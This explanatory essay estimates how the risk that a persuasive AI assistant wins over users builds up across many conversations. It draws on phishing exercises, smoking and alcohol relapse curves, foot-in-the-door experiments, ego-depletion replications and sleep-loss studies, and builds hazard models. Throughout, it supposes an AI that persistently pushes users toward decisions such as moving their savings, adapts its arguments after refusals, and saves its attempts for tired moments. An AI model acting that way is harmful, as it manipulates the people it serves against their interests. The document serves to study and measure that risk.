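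A second conversation with the people who refused in the first does little to distinguish the three populations. The hazard is 1% in the uniform population, 0.99% in the half-immune one and 0.91% in the widely spread one. If the event can happen twice, a second conversation with the people who gave way is much more informative. In the uniform population 1% of them would give way again, compared with 2% in the half-immune one and 10% in the widely spread one. If the event can happen only once, researchers have to wait for the totals to separate, which takes dozens of attempts.

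Observing the same people repeatedly doesn't fully separate differences between people from changes within them. A person who gives way twice may have been easy to persuade all along, or giving way the first time may have made the second time easier. Similarly, the hazard, which is the rate of persuasion among people not yet persuaded, may fall because the most persuadable people give way first or because people learn to resist.

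There is some direct evidence that people differ in how well they resist an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. Those who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. *Talk2AI* covers a longer period. Its 770 participants, all Italian adults, completed personality questionnaires and each had four weekly conversations with the same model on the same topic. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the researchers kept only those who finished all four sessions, so the sample may be missing people who reacted badly to the first conversation.

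### What phishing exercises show

The best large-scale test of these ideas comes from computer security. Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails, which are fake versions of the messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Because the same people receive these emails for months, organisations can measure both the share who click on each email and the share who ever click.

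*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight messages over 15 months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied 19,789 employees of a California hospital system, who received about one message a month for eight months.

| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
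|---|---|---|
| Clicks per message sent | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Clicked at least once, if all staff were alike | 37% | about 65% |
| Clicked at least once, observed | 32% | 56% |

The second row uses the independence formula for the company. For the hospital system, it multiplies the chances of not clicking on each type of message, using the published click rates and numbers of recipients. Both estimates are too high, but not by a huge margin. Most people who clicked did so only once, and Ho and colleagues report that hundreds of employees avoided seven messages and then clicked on the eighth. They conclude that studies with one or a few exposures very likely underestimate how many people are susceptible.

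The differences between people show more clearly in the number who clicked repeatedly. If all the company's staff had been equally likely to click, about 1,050 would have clicked on two or more messages, but 1,448 did. A beta distribution with α of about 0.9 and β of about 15 reproduces both the average click rate and the share who ever clicked, and it implies about 1,440 repeat clickers, close to the observed number. With those parameters, the gap between the two calculations would widen as messages accumulated. After 50 messages, the share who had ever clicked would be 95% under the independence formula and about 74% under the beta-geometric model.

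The experimenters created some of these differences by randomly assigning a third of the company's staff to see no warnings on the messages, a third to see short warnings and a third to see detailed ones. The click rates were about 10%, 3.6% and 3.3%. If people within each third had been alike, 35% of the staff would have clicked at least once, so the warnings explain about two of the five percentage points between the formula's result and the observed total. Age also mattered, and staff aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click repeatedly.

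A training page may have added to the repeat clicking. Half of the company's staff saw it after falling for a message, and this half later clicked more often than the other. But 647 of the staff who never saw the page also clicked on two or more messages, compared with about 460 if they had all been equally likely to click. Some employees who seemed resistant may simply not have opened the messages, because certain staff rarely used a computer at work.

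Unlike differences between people, differences between messages raise the total. If identical people receive one message that 2% of them click and another that 30% click, 31.4% click at least once. If 16% click each message, 29.4% click at least once. Differences between messages therefore cannot explain why the observed totals are lower than the formula predicts.

However, the formula can look accurate by accident. At the hospital system, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month. Compounding that rate over eight months gives 56%, the same as the share who had clicked by the end. The match came from two errors that cancelled out. Click rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about resetting an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy, and the first month's messages were weaker than average, which made the forecast too low. Ignoring the differences between people made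 it too high. The match is therefore not evidence that everyone was equally susceptible.

The number of repeat clickers shows that some hospital staff were more likely to click than others. If they had all been alike, roughly 5% would have clicked on three or more messages and under 1% on four or more, even allowing for some messages being stronger than others. The actual figures were 9.8% and 3.5%, and one person clicked on every message.

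These exercises are only a partial guide to persuasion by an assistant. The messages came from apparently unrelated senders, and nobody adapted them to an employee's earlier refusals. Eight attempts are also too few to show whether some people would resist 250 attempts.

### When the heaviest users are the most susceptible

All these calculations use about the same number of attempts for everyone, but some people talk to an assistant far more than others. If those people are also easier to persuade, the independence formula can give too low a total.

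Suppose that half of all users have 50 conversations a year and half have 450, an average of 250. Suppose also that half have a 0.02% chance of giving way in each conversation and half have a 0.18% chance, an average of 0.1%. The independence formula, applied to the two averages, gives a yearly risk of 22%. If the heavy users are the more resistant half, the true figure is about 9%. If they are the more susceptible half, it is 28%, the average of 56% for the heavy users and 1% for the light ones. A test with equal numbers of heavy and light users, and one conversation each, would give 0.1% in both cases.

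The pattern reverses when the risks are high enough. With chances ten times as large, the total is about 60% if the heavy users are the more resistant half and 55% if they are the more susceptible half. Nearly all the susceptible heavy users are persuaded early in the year, so their remaining conversations add no one to the total.

There is little evidence on whether heavy users are more susceptible. The phishing studies weakly suggest that the kind of use matters more than the amount. Lain and colleagues found no significant difference in clicking between office staff who used computers constantly and staff who rarely used them. People such as shop workers, who mainly used a single specialised program, clicked most. But everyone in the study received the same number of test messages, so it did not measure the effect of receiving more, and findings about computer use may not apply to people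 who confide in an assistant.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people who use an AI often, find it accurate or become attached to it may be more open to its influence. They also suggest that experience might instead teach people when to distrust it. In their experiments, the effect of experience depended on whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those who did were persuaded 21% of the time by an assistant that was always wrong and 67% of the time by one that was always right. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time. Heavy users may therefore become more careful where they soon discover mistakes, such as when code fails to run, but stay just as easy to persuade where they never find out. Because everyone in the experiments had the same five conversations, Jones and colleagues could not test whether the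 people who choose to talk to an assistant most are also the easiest to persuade.

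## What relapse studies show about risk over time

Researchers have spent more than fifty years recording how long people who quit cigarettes, alcohol or heroin hold out before they relapse. Few comparable records exist of how long people hold out against an AI that keeps trying to persuade them. Relapse is a candidate model for repeated persuasion because someone who has quit smoking, for example, has resolved to refuse something and is tempted again and again. Even where the findings about smokers do not carry over, the methods apply to any event that happens after a period of resistance.

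### Measuring how long resistance lasts

A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of people who have not yet relapsed at each point in time. Suppose 100 people stop smoking on the same day. In the first week 40 start again, and at the end of that week the researchers lose touch with 10 of the other 60. In the second week, 10 of the remaining 50 start again. The chance of getting through the first week is 60%, and the chance of then getting through the second is 80%, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate for two weeks is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%.

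Statisticians call the loss of those 10 people censoring, which happens when the study ends or a person leaves it before the event occurs. The 10 count as abstinent for the first week and then drop out of the calculation. Treating them all as smokers, as many smoking trials do, would put abstinence at 40%, and leaving them out from the start would put it at 44%. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who disappear are as likely to relapse as those who stay, which is doubtful for ex-smokers who stop answering a researcher's calls and for users who delete an app.

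The curve stops when the study stops, and extending it requires a formula for the hazard. A common choice is the Weibull model, in which the total hazard built up by time t is:

H = a × tᵏ

Here a is the total after one unit of time, such as a week, and k is the shape. The hazard rises over time when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in the simple formula for repeated attempts. When k is 0.5, for example, the hazard halves every time t quadruples.

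The Cox model is used instead to compare people. It multiplies a baseline hazard, which can have any shape over time, by a factor for each characteristic. Each time someone relapses, the model compares that person with everyone still abstinent at that moment. In *Association of Electronic Nicotine Delivery System Use With Cigarette Smoking Relapse*, a study of former smokers in the United States, the factor for each additional year since quitting was 0.85. Someone who quit five years earlier than another person would therefore have about 44% of that person's hazard (0.85⁵).

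Because the model compares people afresh at each relapse, it can use characteristics that change over time, such as the number of counselling sessions attended so far. Using the final number instead can be badly misleading. *Patterns and predictors of smoking relapse among inpatient smoking intervention participants* covers 463 hospital patients in Korea. Relapse was most common in the first four weeks among patients who had five sessions or fewer, and between weeks 13 and 24 among those who had six or more. Counselling may have delayed relapse, but a patient who relapsed in week two also had little time to attend six sessions. The same mistake could make a long chat history look protective, because a user persuaded in week two had no time to build one up.

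### The shape of the relapse curve

The idea that different addictions share one relapse curve goes back to a two-page article by Hunt, Barnett and Branch (1971), *Relapse rates in addiction programs*. They plotted the share of people still abstinent after treatment for heroin, tobacco or alcohol addiction, and the three curves nearly coincided. Each fell steeply for about three months and then levelled off.

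Kirshenbaum, Olsen and Bickel (2009), in *A quantitative review of the ubiquitous relapse curve*, compared how well several mathematical curves fit data from 20 alcohol and tobacco treatment studies. They found that one type of curve could describe relapse for both substances, with relapse slowing over time. If so, they argued, a common mechanism must shape the curve whatever the drug or treatment.

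People who quit without help relapse even faster. In *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers*, Hughes, Keely and Naud (2004) found eight usable relapse curves, in which most relapse happened within eight days. Only 3% to 5% of unaided quitters stayed abstinent for six to twelve months. If the early rate had continued, with half of the remaining quitters relapsing every eight days, only about one in seven million would have lasted six months. The eight curves still differed after the reviewers adjusted them to end at a similar level, which counts against a universal shape.

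The hazard of relapse is much lower after a year of abstinence. Yong, Borland and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse*, analysed surveys of 1,914 former smokers in Canada, the United States, England and Australia, taken roughly two years apart. Among those who had quit less than a year before one survey, 16.6% were smoking again at the next, compared with 4.4% of those who had quit at least a year before.

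The 16.6% seems low compared with the figures for unaided quitters because the survey could include only people who were still abstinent at the time. Most people who relapse within days never enter such a sample. An evaluation that recruits existing users of an assistant has the same gap, because any persuasion in their first week of use happened before the evaluation began.

### From one week to one year

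Suppose that 10% of people give way in the first week. The total hazard is then −ln(0.9), or 0.105, after one week and 0.105 × 52ᵏ after a year, so the one-year total depends only on the shape parameter k.

| Weibull shape | 1 week | 4 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 10% | 34% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 53% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 14% | 25% | 40% |

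A one-week study can't distinguish between the three rows, however many people it includes. Following the same people for four weeks helps a lot, because the totals have separated by then, but the one-year figure remains uncertain. If 19% of 1,000 participants had given way by week four, chance alone would leave a one-year forecast of anywhere from about 43% to 64%, even if the Weibull model is correct.

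Assuming a constant hazard of relapse can greatly underestimate long-term abstinence. *Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials of pharmacological interventions* (Jackson, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) combined 43 trials of drugs for quitting smoking. Among participants given a placebo, 16.2% were still abstinent after 12 weeks and 8.3% after a year. A constant hazard that left 16.2% abstinent at 12 weeks would leave 0.04% at a year, about one two-hundredth of the observed figure. A Weibull curve through these two observed points has a shape parameter of about 0.21.

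For the Korean hospital patients, a forecast based on early relapses has the opposite error and is too low. About 22% relapsed in the first 12 weeks, but 49% of those still abstinent relapsed in the next 12. A constant hazard based on the first 12 weeks would forecast that 65% relapsed within a year, but 73% did. Assuming a falling hazard would have made the forecast even lower. Whatever held these patients back at first, perhaps the counselling or the illness that put them in hospital, seems to have worn off.

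### People who never relapse

A power curve fitted most of the trial data better than the other three types of curve that Jackson and colleagues tried. In a power curve, the hazard is proportional to 1/t. The placebo group's hazard was about 3.2% a week at week 12 and 0.7% a week at the end of the year.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the power curve may also work beyond a year, citing longer studies in which about 30% of people abstinent for a year relapsed within the next ten years. But the curve they fitted to the placebo group implies about 60%. Even a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t falls too slowly to match the longer studies. In three long-term studies summarised in *Does Effectiveness of Adolescent Smoking-Cessation Intervention Endure Into Young Adulthood?*, relapse among people abstinent for more than five or six years was about 2% or less, so for practical purposes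 some ex-smokers have stopped for good.

A model with a resistant share allows for this directly. If a share r of people will never relapse, and S(t) is the survival curve for everyone else, then:

survival = r + (1 − r) × S(t)

The half-immune population in the previous section was an example, with r at 50%. Dekimpe, Van de Gucht and colleagues (1998), in *Long-Run Abstinence After Narcotics Abuse*, fitted a model of this kind to data on more than 800 people treated with methadone in California. The model estimates separately whether each person will ever relapse and, if so, when. They found that short-run success did not automatically lead to long-run abstinence. A safeguard against persuasion could fail in the same way, by delaying when people give way without increasing the number who never do.

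A survival curve can also level off when everyone starts at risk, provided the risk fades fast enough. The Dutch model in *Dynamic effects of smoking cessation on disease incidence* gives every former smoker a relapse hazard of αβ × exp(−βs) after s years of abstinence. The total hazard over unlimited time is α, so a share exp(−α) of former smokers never relapses, which is 37% if α is 1.

The two models can produce exactly the same survival curve, but they imply different outcomes if the temptation later grows stronger, because people whose risk had merely faded could become vulnerable again. Establishing that a curve has levelled off at all also takes a long study. *33 Year Follow up of Narcotics Addicts* (2001) traced heroin users in California and found that patterns of use were remarkably stable for the group as a whole, and that for some people the addiction had lasted a lifetime.

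### One drink and a year of drinking

All these curves require a definition of the event. Addiction researchers distinguish a lapse, which is a single slip, from a relapse, which is a return to the old pattern of use. Among smokers, a lapse nearly always leads to a relapse. Garvey, Bliss and colleagues (1992), in *Predictors of smoking relapse among self-quitters*, followed 235 people for a year and found that those who smoked at all after quitting had a 95% chance of going back to regular smoking.

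Many people who drink after alcohol treatment later stop. Zywiak, Kenna and Westerberg (2011), in *Beyond the Ubiquitous Relapse Curve*, point out that a curve of time to first drink does not distinguish a person who has one drink on day 30 and then stops from a person who drinks a case of beer every day from then on. They reanalysed data on 550 people after alcohol treatment, classifying each person's drinking in each of 13 four-week periods. The times to first drink formed the familiar relapse curve, and only 26% of people were abstinent throughout. But 57% were abstinent when last observed, so about three in ten had drunk at some point and then stopped.

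Abstinence and very heavy drinking were fairly stable, and at least 70% of people in each state were still in it four weeks later. Light or moderate drinking was unstable. Only 36% of people stayed in that state from one period to the next, and the second most common outcome was a return to abstinence.

In persuasion, a small purchase or a moment of agreement might correspond to a lapse, and a lasting commitment to a relapse. A study should record both, along with people's later behaviour.

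### How one lapse leads to another

The psychologist Alan Marlatt proposed that a slip so often becomes a relapse because of what he called the abstinence violation effect. A person who breaks an absolute rule once blames their own weakness, feels guilty and loses confidence that they can keep the rule, which makes the next slip more likely. Kirchner's dissertation *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* (2008) describes the predicted result as an accelerating downward spiral.

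Momentary-assessment studies can test this because participants report their feelings and behaviour during ordinary days instead of recalling them months later. In one such study, 305 people who had quit smoking used palmtop computers to record any smoking and how confident they were of staying abstinent. Low confidence on one day predicted a first lapse on the next. After a lapse, daily changes in confidence predicted who would relapse, even when the researchers accounted for how much each person was already smoking.

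This fits Marlatt's account but doesn't prove it, because people may lose confidence when they correctly sense that they are about to give in. The 95% figure has a similar problem, since people who lapse probably found abstinence harder to begin with. An experiment can separate the effect of a lapse from differences between people who lapse and people who don't. *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011) randomly assigned 63 smokers who had been abstinent for 48 hours either to smoke two cigarettes or to wait half an hour without smoking. It concluded that surges in craving after a lapse influence relapse. That mechanism depends on nicotine, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect after a person's first concession to a chatbot.

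### First concessions to a persuader

A closer parallel is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In one, they asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About two weeks earlier, a different person had asked some of them to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Of that group, 76% agreed to the large sign, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

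Freedman and Fraser chose at random who received the first request, so the difference cannot be due to some householders being more obliging. They suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. This process differs from the one Marlatt described because it involves no broken promise or guilt, but either could make a second concession more likely than the first.

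Most later experiments found much smaller effects. When Beaman and colleagues reviewed them in 1983, nearly half showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. It may also matter who asks and when. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger reported in 1999 that the technique backfired when the same person made the second request immediately after the first, but not when there was a delay or a different person asked. An assistant is always the same requester, but it can easily delay the second request.

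Even a moderate effect would matter over a year. Suppose that each week, 5% of the people who have not yet granted a small request do so, and that granting it triples their weekly chance of agreeing to something serious, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A study of the first week would find a hazard of 0.1%, which compounds to about 5% over a year. But the hazard would rise with time, unlike the usual relapse curve, as more people made the small concession. After six months nearly three-quarters would have made it, and the group's hazard would be about 0.25%. The true total for the year would be about 11%.

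### Where the comparison breaks down

An ex-smoker's craving is internal and usually fades. *Smoking patterns and the intention to quit in German cancer patients* cites a study by Segan and colleagues, which found that the temptation to smoke fell and then stabilised after about a month. The relapse hazard therefore probably falls partly because temptation weakens. There is no reason to expect an AI's attempts at persuasion to weaken on the same schedule, and they may become more effective as it learns about the person.

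Late relapses are a better parallel, because more of them have outside causes. Albuquerque, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons for smoking relapse according to time since quit attempt*, asked 1,305 people at a Brazilian clinic why they had gone back to smoking. Of those who had relapsed within six months, 45% mentioned dependence or strong cravings, compared with 20.5% of those who had lasted longer. Those who relapsed later more often mentioned everyday stress (35.5% against 23.1%) and risky situations such as parties or bars (19.6% against 9.2%). In *Smoking relapse reasons among current smokers with previous cessation experience in Shanghai*, the main reason for late relapse was the need to socialise. Everyone in both studies had relapsed and was explaining it from memory, so the answers don't show how much a party raises an ex-smoker's risk of relapse. They suggest that outside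 pressure can still cause a relapse long after cravings have declined.

A smoker who relapses also returns to something familiar and needs only a cigarette, while a person persuaded to move their savings does something new, which may take several steps and some trust in the adviser. There is no obvious reason for most such decisions to come in the first eight days, and the hazard could well start low and rise. Smokers who quit also know what they have resolved to refuse, but a user may not realise that an assistant is trying to persuade them, and so may never have decided to resist.

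The shape values from smoking studies should therefore not go into a forecast of AI persuasion. A Weibull shape of 0.21 describes people on a placebo in a smoking trial, and it would be reckless to assume that a persistent agent's success declines as fast. But the problem of extrapolating from one week does not depend on nicotine, nor does the difference between having ever given way and still being persuaded. Differences between people would still lower the group's hazard over time.

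The levelling-off in relapse is harder to apply to persuasion by an AI, because an AI can change its arguments after a refusal. The parties and bad days at work that can tempt an ex-smoker don't adapt in this way. If the number of people giving way to an AI levels off after three months, the people who remain may be resistant to persuasion in general, or only to the arguments it has used so far.

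## Whether resisting wears people down

If refusing wears people down, an AI might eventually persuade someone who has refused it for months without making any new arguments. The reasoning is that refusing takes self-control, which runs short with use, while software never gets tired. The hazard would then rise over the months, and the simple formula would underestimate the cumulative risk.

This argument depends on ego depletion, the hypothesis that exerting self-control temporarily weakens later self-control. Psychologists have tested it hundreds of times and still disagree about whether it is real. Even if it is, the effect is temporary, and a weakness that is gone by the next morning can't build up over a year.

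### Radishes, puzzles and 198 tests

*Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) made the idea famous. In its best-known experiment, 67 students arrived hungry. Some had to eat radishes while leaving a plate of chocolates and fresh cookies alone, others could eat the chocolate, and a third group saw no food. All of them then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the chocolate eaters after about 19. The researchers concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up some of a limited inner resource that people also need in order to persist.

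Most later experiments follow the same plan. One group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do a second demanding task. Hagger, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*, combined 83 studies containing 198 such tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62. The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. With a d of 0.62, a random member of the group given the easier first task would outperform a random member of the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

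Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, had failed to produce the effect themselves and turned to this meta-analysis for advice on designing an experiment. They noticed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave out the rest. A small experiment gives an imprecise estimate, so it reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large difference. If mostly significant results are published, the small experiments among them will exaggerate the effect. They fitted a line relating the size of each effect to its imprecision and extended it to an imaginary experiment with perfect precision, where the effect was no different from zero.

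Such corrections are unreliable. In *Is Ego Depletion Real?*, Friese, Loschelder and colleagues (2019) report that several correction methods, applied to the same 198 tests, gave estimates from −0.10 to 0.50. A stricter meta-analysis by Carter and colleagues (2015) gave 0.43 before correction and between −0.27 and 0.24 after it. A negative value would mean that using self-control improves it a few minutes later, which hardly anyone believes. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) replied to the first criticisms by arguing that it was premature to dismiss the effect, and then helped to organise a much larger experiment.

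### The large replications

Three projects have since run the same experiment in many laboratories, with plans published in advance so that nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the data.

| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

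*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reported a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15, which is compatible with a small effect or none. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading researcher on depletion, objected to the choice of task. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they said they had approved the task under pressure because there were no viable alternatives, and promised their own replication with "well-tested procedures".

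The promised project was *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Specialists in depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories voted on them. At 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On the next page, half kept the same rule and half followed a fiddly one about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures, two of them impossible, without lifting the pen, and rang a bell to give up. At the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

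The combined effect of 0.06 was not statistically significant. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.3, the size the team had specified beforehand. Participants who had followed the complicated rule gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes. When the researchers included the 30% of participants removed by their exclusion criteria, the overall effect was 0.08 and significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), the 12-laboratory study, also found a small but significant effect.

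The difference between 0.62 and 0.06 would matter a great deal to someone resisting an AI. Suppose a person's resistance varies from moment to moment along a bell curve, and they give way in the lowest 1% of moments. If their resistance fell by 0.62 standard deviations, they would give way in about 4.4% of moments, compared with about 1.2% if it fell by 0.06.

### Were the tasks too easy?

Defenders of the theory argue that a few minutes of crossing out letters don't tire anyone much. The 36-laboratory data partly support them. Participants given the demanding tasks rated them much harder than the others rated the easier tasks, but their average fatigue was 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.89 for the others. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue only after the second task, so some may have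 felt tired because that task had gone badly.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to wear people down. Participants rated writing without the letters A and N as much harder than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), yet their later answers were almost exactly as good as everyone else's (d = 0.01). If each act of self-control drained a common reserve, this task should have produced one of the clearer effects.

Friese and colleagues also consider other defences of the idea that resisting wears people down. The 2015 meta-analysis used only 116 of the 620 experiments it found, and ten graduate students had run 28% of them. A demanding task may also make participants more interested in the study, which would hide a real loss of self-control. Friese and colleagues wrote before the 36-laboratory results, and concluded that the evidence should not convince either side.

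The theory has also changed. Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley, in *Conserving Self-Control Strength*, found that tired people who expected to need self-control later did worse on a task in between, apparently because they were saving their effort. In a 2024 review, Baumeister and three colleagues also emphasised conservation over exhaustion, called for longer and stronger manipulations, and regarded the effect as well established. That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the multi-laboratory results unless one discounts results from brief tasks, and most of the original evidence came from brief tasks too.

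Longer tasks do seem to change people's choices. In a 2022 study of 40 people, Wiehler and colleagues gave some participants hard mental tasks and others easy ones for most of a working day. Those with the hard tasks came to favour rewards that arrived sooner or took less effort. The experiment is a better model of a tiring day than ten minutes of crossing out letters, but it was small and did not measure persuasion or what happened after a night's sleep.

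### Experiments on persuasion itself

None of the multi-laboratory projects measured persuasion, so the evidence that tired people are easier to persuade comes from much smaller studies. In *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) had participants do an easy or a demanding task and then read a message supporting a policy they opposed. Those who had done the demanding task resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that arguing back takes effort, so tired people accept bad arguments they would reject when rested.

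In four studies from 2008, Edward Burkley tested whether resisting persuasion tires people and whether tired people are easier to persuade. In one study, people who had resisted a message about something that affected them personally gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams. In the other three, Burkley first tired people by having them squeeze a handgrip or try not to think of a white bear, and they were then easier to persuade. *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011), a blog post, includes the abstract of the studies, and *Taxonomy of Depleting and Dependent Self-Control Tasks*, a supplement to the 2010 meta-analysis, lists the tasks.

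The two papers disagree about when tiredness matters. Wheeler and colleagues found the effect mainly with weak arguments, while Burkley found it mainly with strong ones, reasoning that strong arguments take more effort to resist. Either pattern can be explained after the fact, so a replication that predicts one of them beforehand would be useful. No large multi-laboratory study has tried to replicate either paper. None of these experiments had people refuse a persuader and then face the same persuader again, which is the situation the wearing-down argument describes.

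Three later experiments, reported in *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, 2018), tested whether tired people also act differently. Half of the participants first did a tiring task, copying a text in a foreign language with the wrong hand and without the letter "e" or the space bar. In the first experiment, meat eaters then watched a film in favour of veganism. The tired group rated veganism 6.4 out of 9, and the others rated it 5.5. But when they chose a restaurant for a possible free meal, 48% of the tired group and 52% of the others picked a vegan one.

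In the second experiment, participants who had watched a film about kindness could donate some of the 15 shekels they had earned. Tired participants expressed warmer attitudes to helping others than rested ones did but gave less, an average of 2.9 shekels compared with 4.8. In the third, tired participants who read an article about the dangers of sugar turned against sugar more than rested ones did, but they were no less likely to choose a sugary drink, and their choices were more habitual. Itzchakov and colleagues conclude that tired people agree more easily but fall back on what they usually do.

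This would protect a user who habitually says no, but not one who habitually clicks "accept". Pressure may also matter. Itzchakov and colleagues point out that their participants read the request on a screen, while a live person pressed the participants in earlier experiments, which found that tired people complied more with requests such as giving to charity. A conversational AI falls somewhere in between, because it appears on a screen but can answer a refusal.

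The samples were too small to reliably detect effects of the size found in the large replications. Itzchakov and colleagues had 98, 104 and 137 participants, and Friese and colleagues describe small samples as typical of depletion research. If the true effect were 0.10, an experiment with 98 people would find a significant difference in the expected direction only about 7% of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take more than 3,000 people. Either tiredness affects persuasion far more than it affects performance on puzzles, or the published experiments are the ones that happened to get significant results by chance.

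There is also evidence that tired people can become harder to persuade. *Mindless resistance to persuasion* reports four experiments in which people with low self-control complied less, or responded more negatively, when the situation offered an easy reason to refuse, such as a disclaimer on an advertisement or a sign that other people disliked the product. In *Forewarned is forearmed* (Janssen, Fennis and Pruyn, 2010), tired people who knew an attempt at influence was coming saved their effort for it and complied less. A user who has learned to expect a sales pitch every evening might therefore resist it better when tired than laboratory averages suggest.

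### Everyday temptations and tired doctors

Outside the laboratory, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues signalled about 200 people at random moments for a week and asked whether they felt a desire, whether they were trying to resist it and whether they succeeded. The participants reported about 7,000 desires, according to *Self-control*, Baumeister's article for the British Psychological Society. In a 2012 paper on these data, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister found that people were less successful at resisting a desire the more often and the more recently they had resisted earlier ones that day.

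This is the closest match to the claim in ordinary life, but nobody assigned the temptations at random. A bad day at work might both increase cravings and make them harder to resist. A later study by Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) followed students over a semester and found that those who met more temptations felt more depleted and made less progress towards their goals. Actively resisting the temptations made little difference. On that evidence, being asked repeatedly may tire people more than refusing does, so a persistent assistant could still wear them down.

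Studies of doctors' prescriptions don't depend on people reporting their own failures. In 2014, Linder and colleagues examined more than 20,000 visits for coughs, colds and similar infections, for which patients often want antibiotics they don't need. The odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. The odds rose in both the morning and afternoon sessions, as they would if a lunch break restored some resistance. Fatigue isn't the only possible cause, because doctors running late may also have prescribed antibiotics to avoid spending time explaining why they weren't needed.

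### Losing a night's sleep

Sleep loss impairs attention and judgement whether or not self-control draws on a limited resource. In the most relevant experiment, a 2016 study of false confessions, Frenda and colleagues warned 88 students never to press the Escape key during computer tasks because doing so would destroy data. Later, half of the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. Of the students who had slept, 18% signed at the first request, compared with 50% of those who had not. After a second request to those who had refused, the totals were 39% and 68%.

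Signing a false statement about a key is much less serious than handing over savings, and the students may have come to doubt their own memories. Still, the difference is far larger than any in the depletion replications, and it is a difference in how often people gave way to a direct request. But it followed a whole night without sleep, which few people go through often, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

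### Fatigue in a hazard model

Suppose that an assistant makes five attempts a day, and that a fully rested person has a 0.01% chance of giving way in each. Every refusal adds some fatigue, which raises the hazard of the next attempt:

hazard = h₀ × (1 + c × F)

Here h₀ is the rested hazard, F is the number of refusals whose strain has not yet worn off, and c is the strength of the effect. If c is 0.2, each refusal raises the hazard by a fifth of h₀. Over the first day the hazard rises from 0.010% at the first attempt to 0.018% at the fifth, and the five add up to 0.07%, compared with 0.05% without fatigue.

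If a night's sleep removes all the fatigue, F returns to zero every morning, so someone who has refused for 249 days faces the same hazard on day 250 as on day 1. Fatigue still raises the cumulative risk after 250 days from 12% to 16%. About 26% of the people who give way do so at the last attempt of the day, compared with 14% at the first. An agent that saved its attempts for tired moments would raise the average hazard further, but the hazard still wouldn't climb from month to month.

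Sleep may remove only part of the fatigue. If a share r remains each morning, F builds up until a night's rest removes as much as a day of refusals adds. With five refusals a day, the morning level of F settles at 5r/(1 − r). The table gives the total hazard for a day's five attempts and the share of people who have given in by the end.

| Fatigue left next morning | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 250 | Given way after 250 days |
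|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of fatigue | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 12% |
| None | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 16% |
| Half | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 26% |
| 80% | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 49% |
| 98% | 0.07% | 0.35% | 1.2% | 2.5% | over 99% |

The hazard levels off within a week if half of the fatigue remains each morning, and in about two weeks if 80% remains. It would still be climbing noticeably after three months only if a night's rest removed less than about 3% of the accumulated fatigue. The last row also assumes that the effect of fatigue has no ceiling, so that by the end each attempt is about 50 times as likely to succeed as it was with a rested person.

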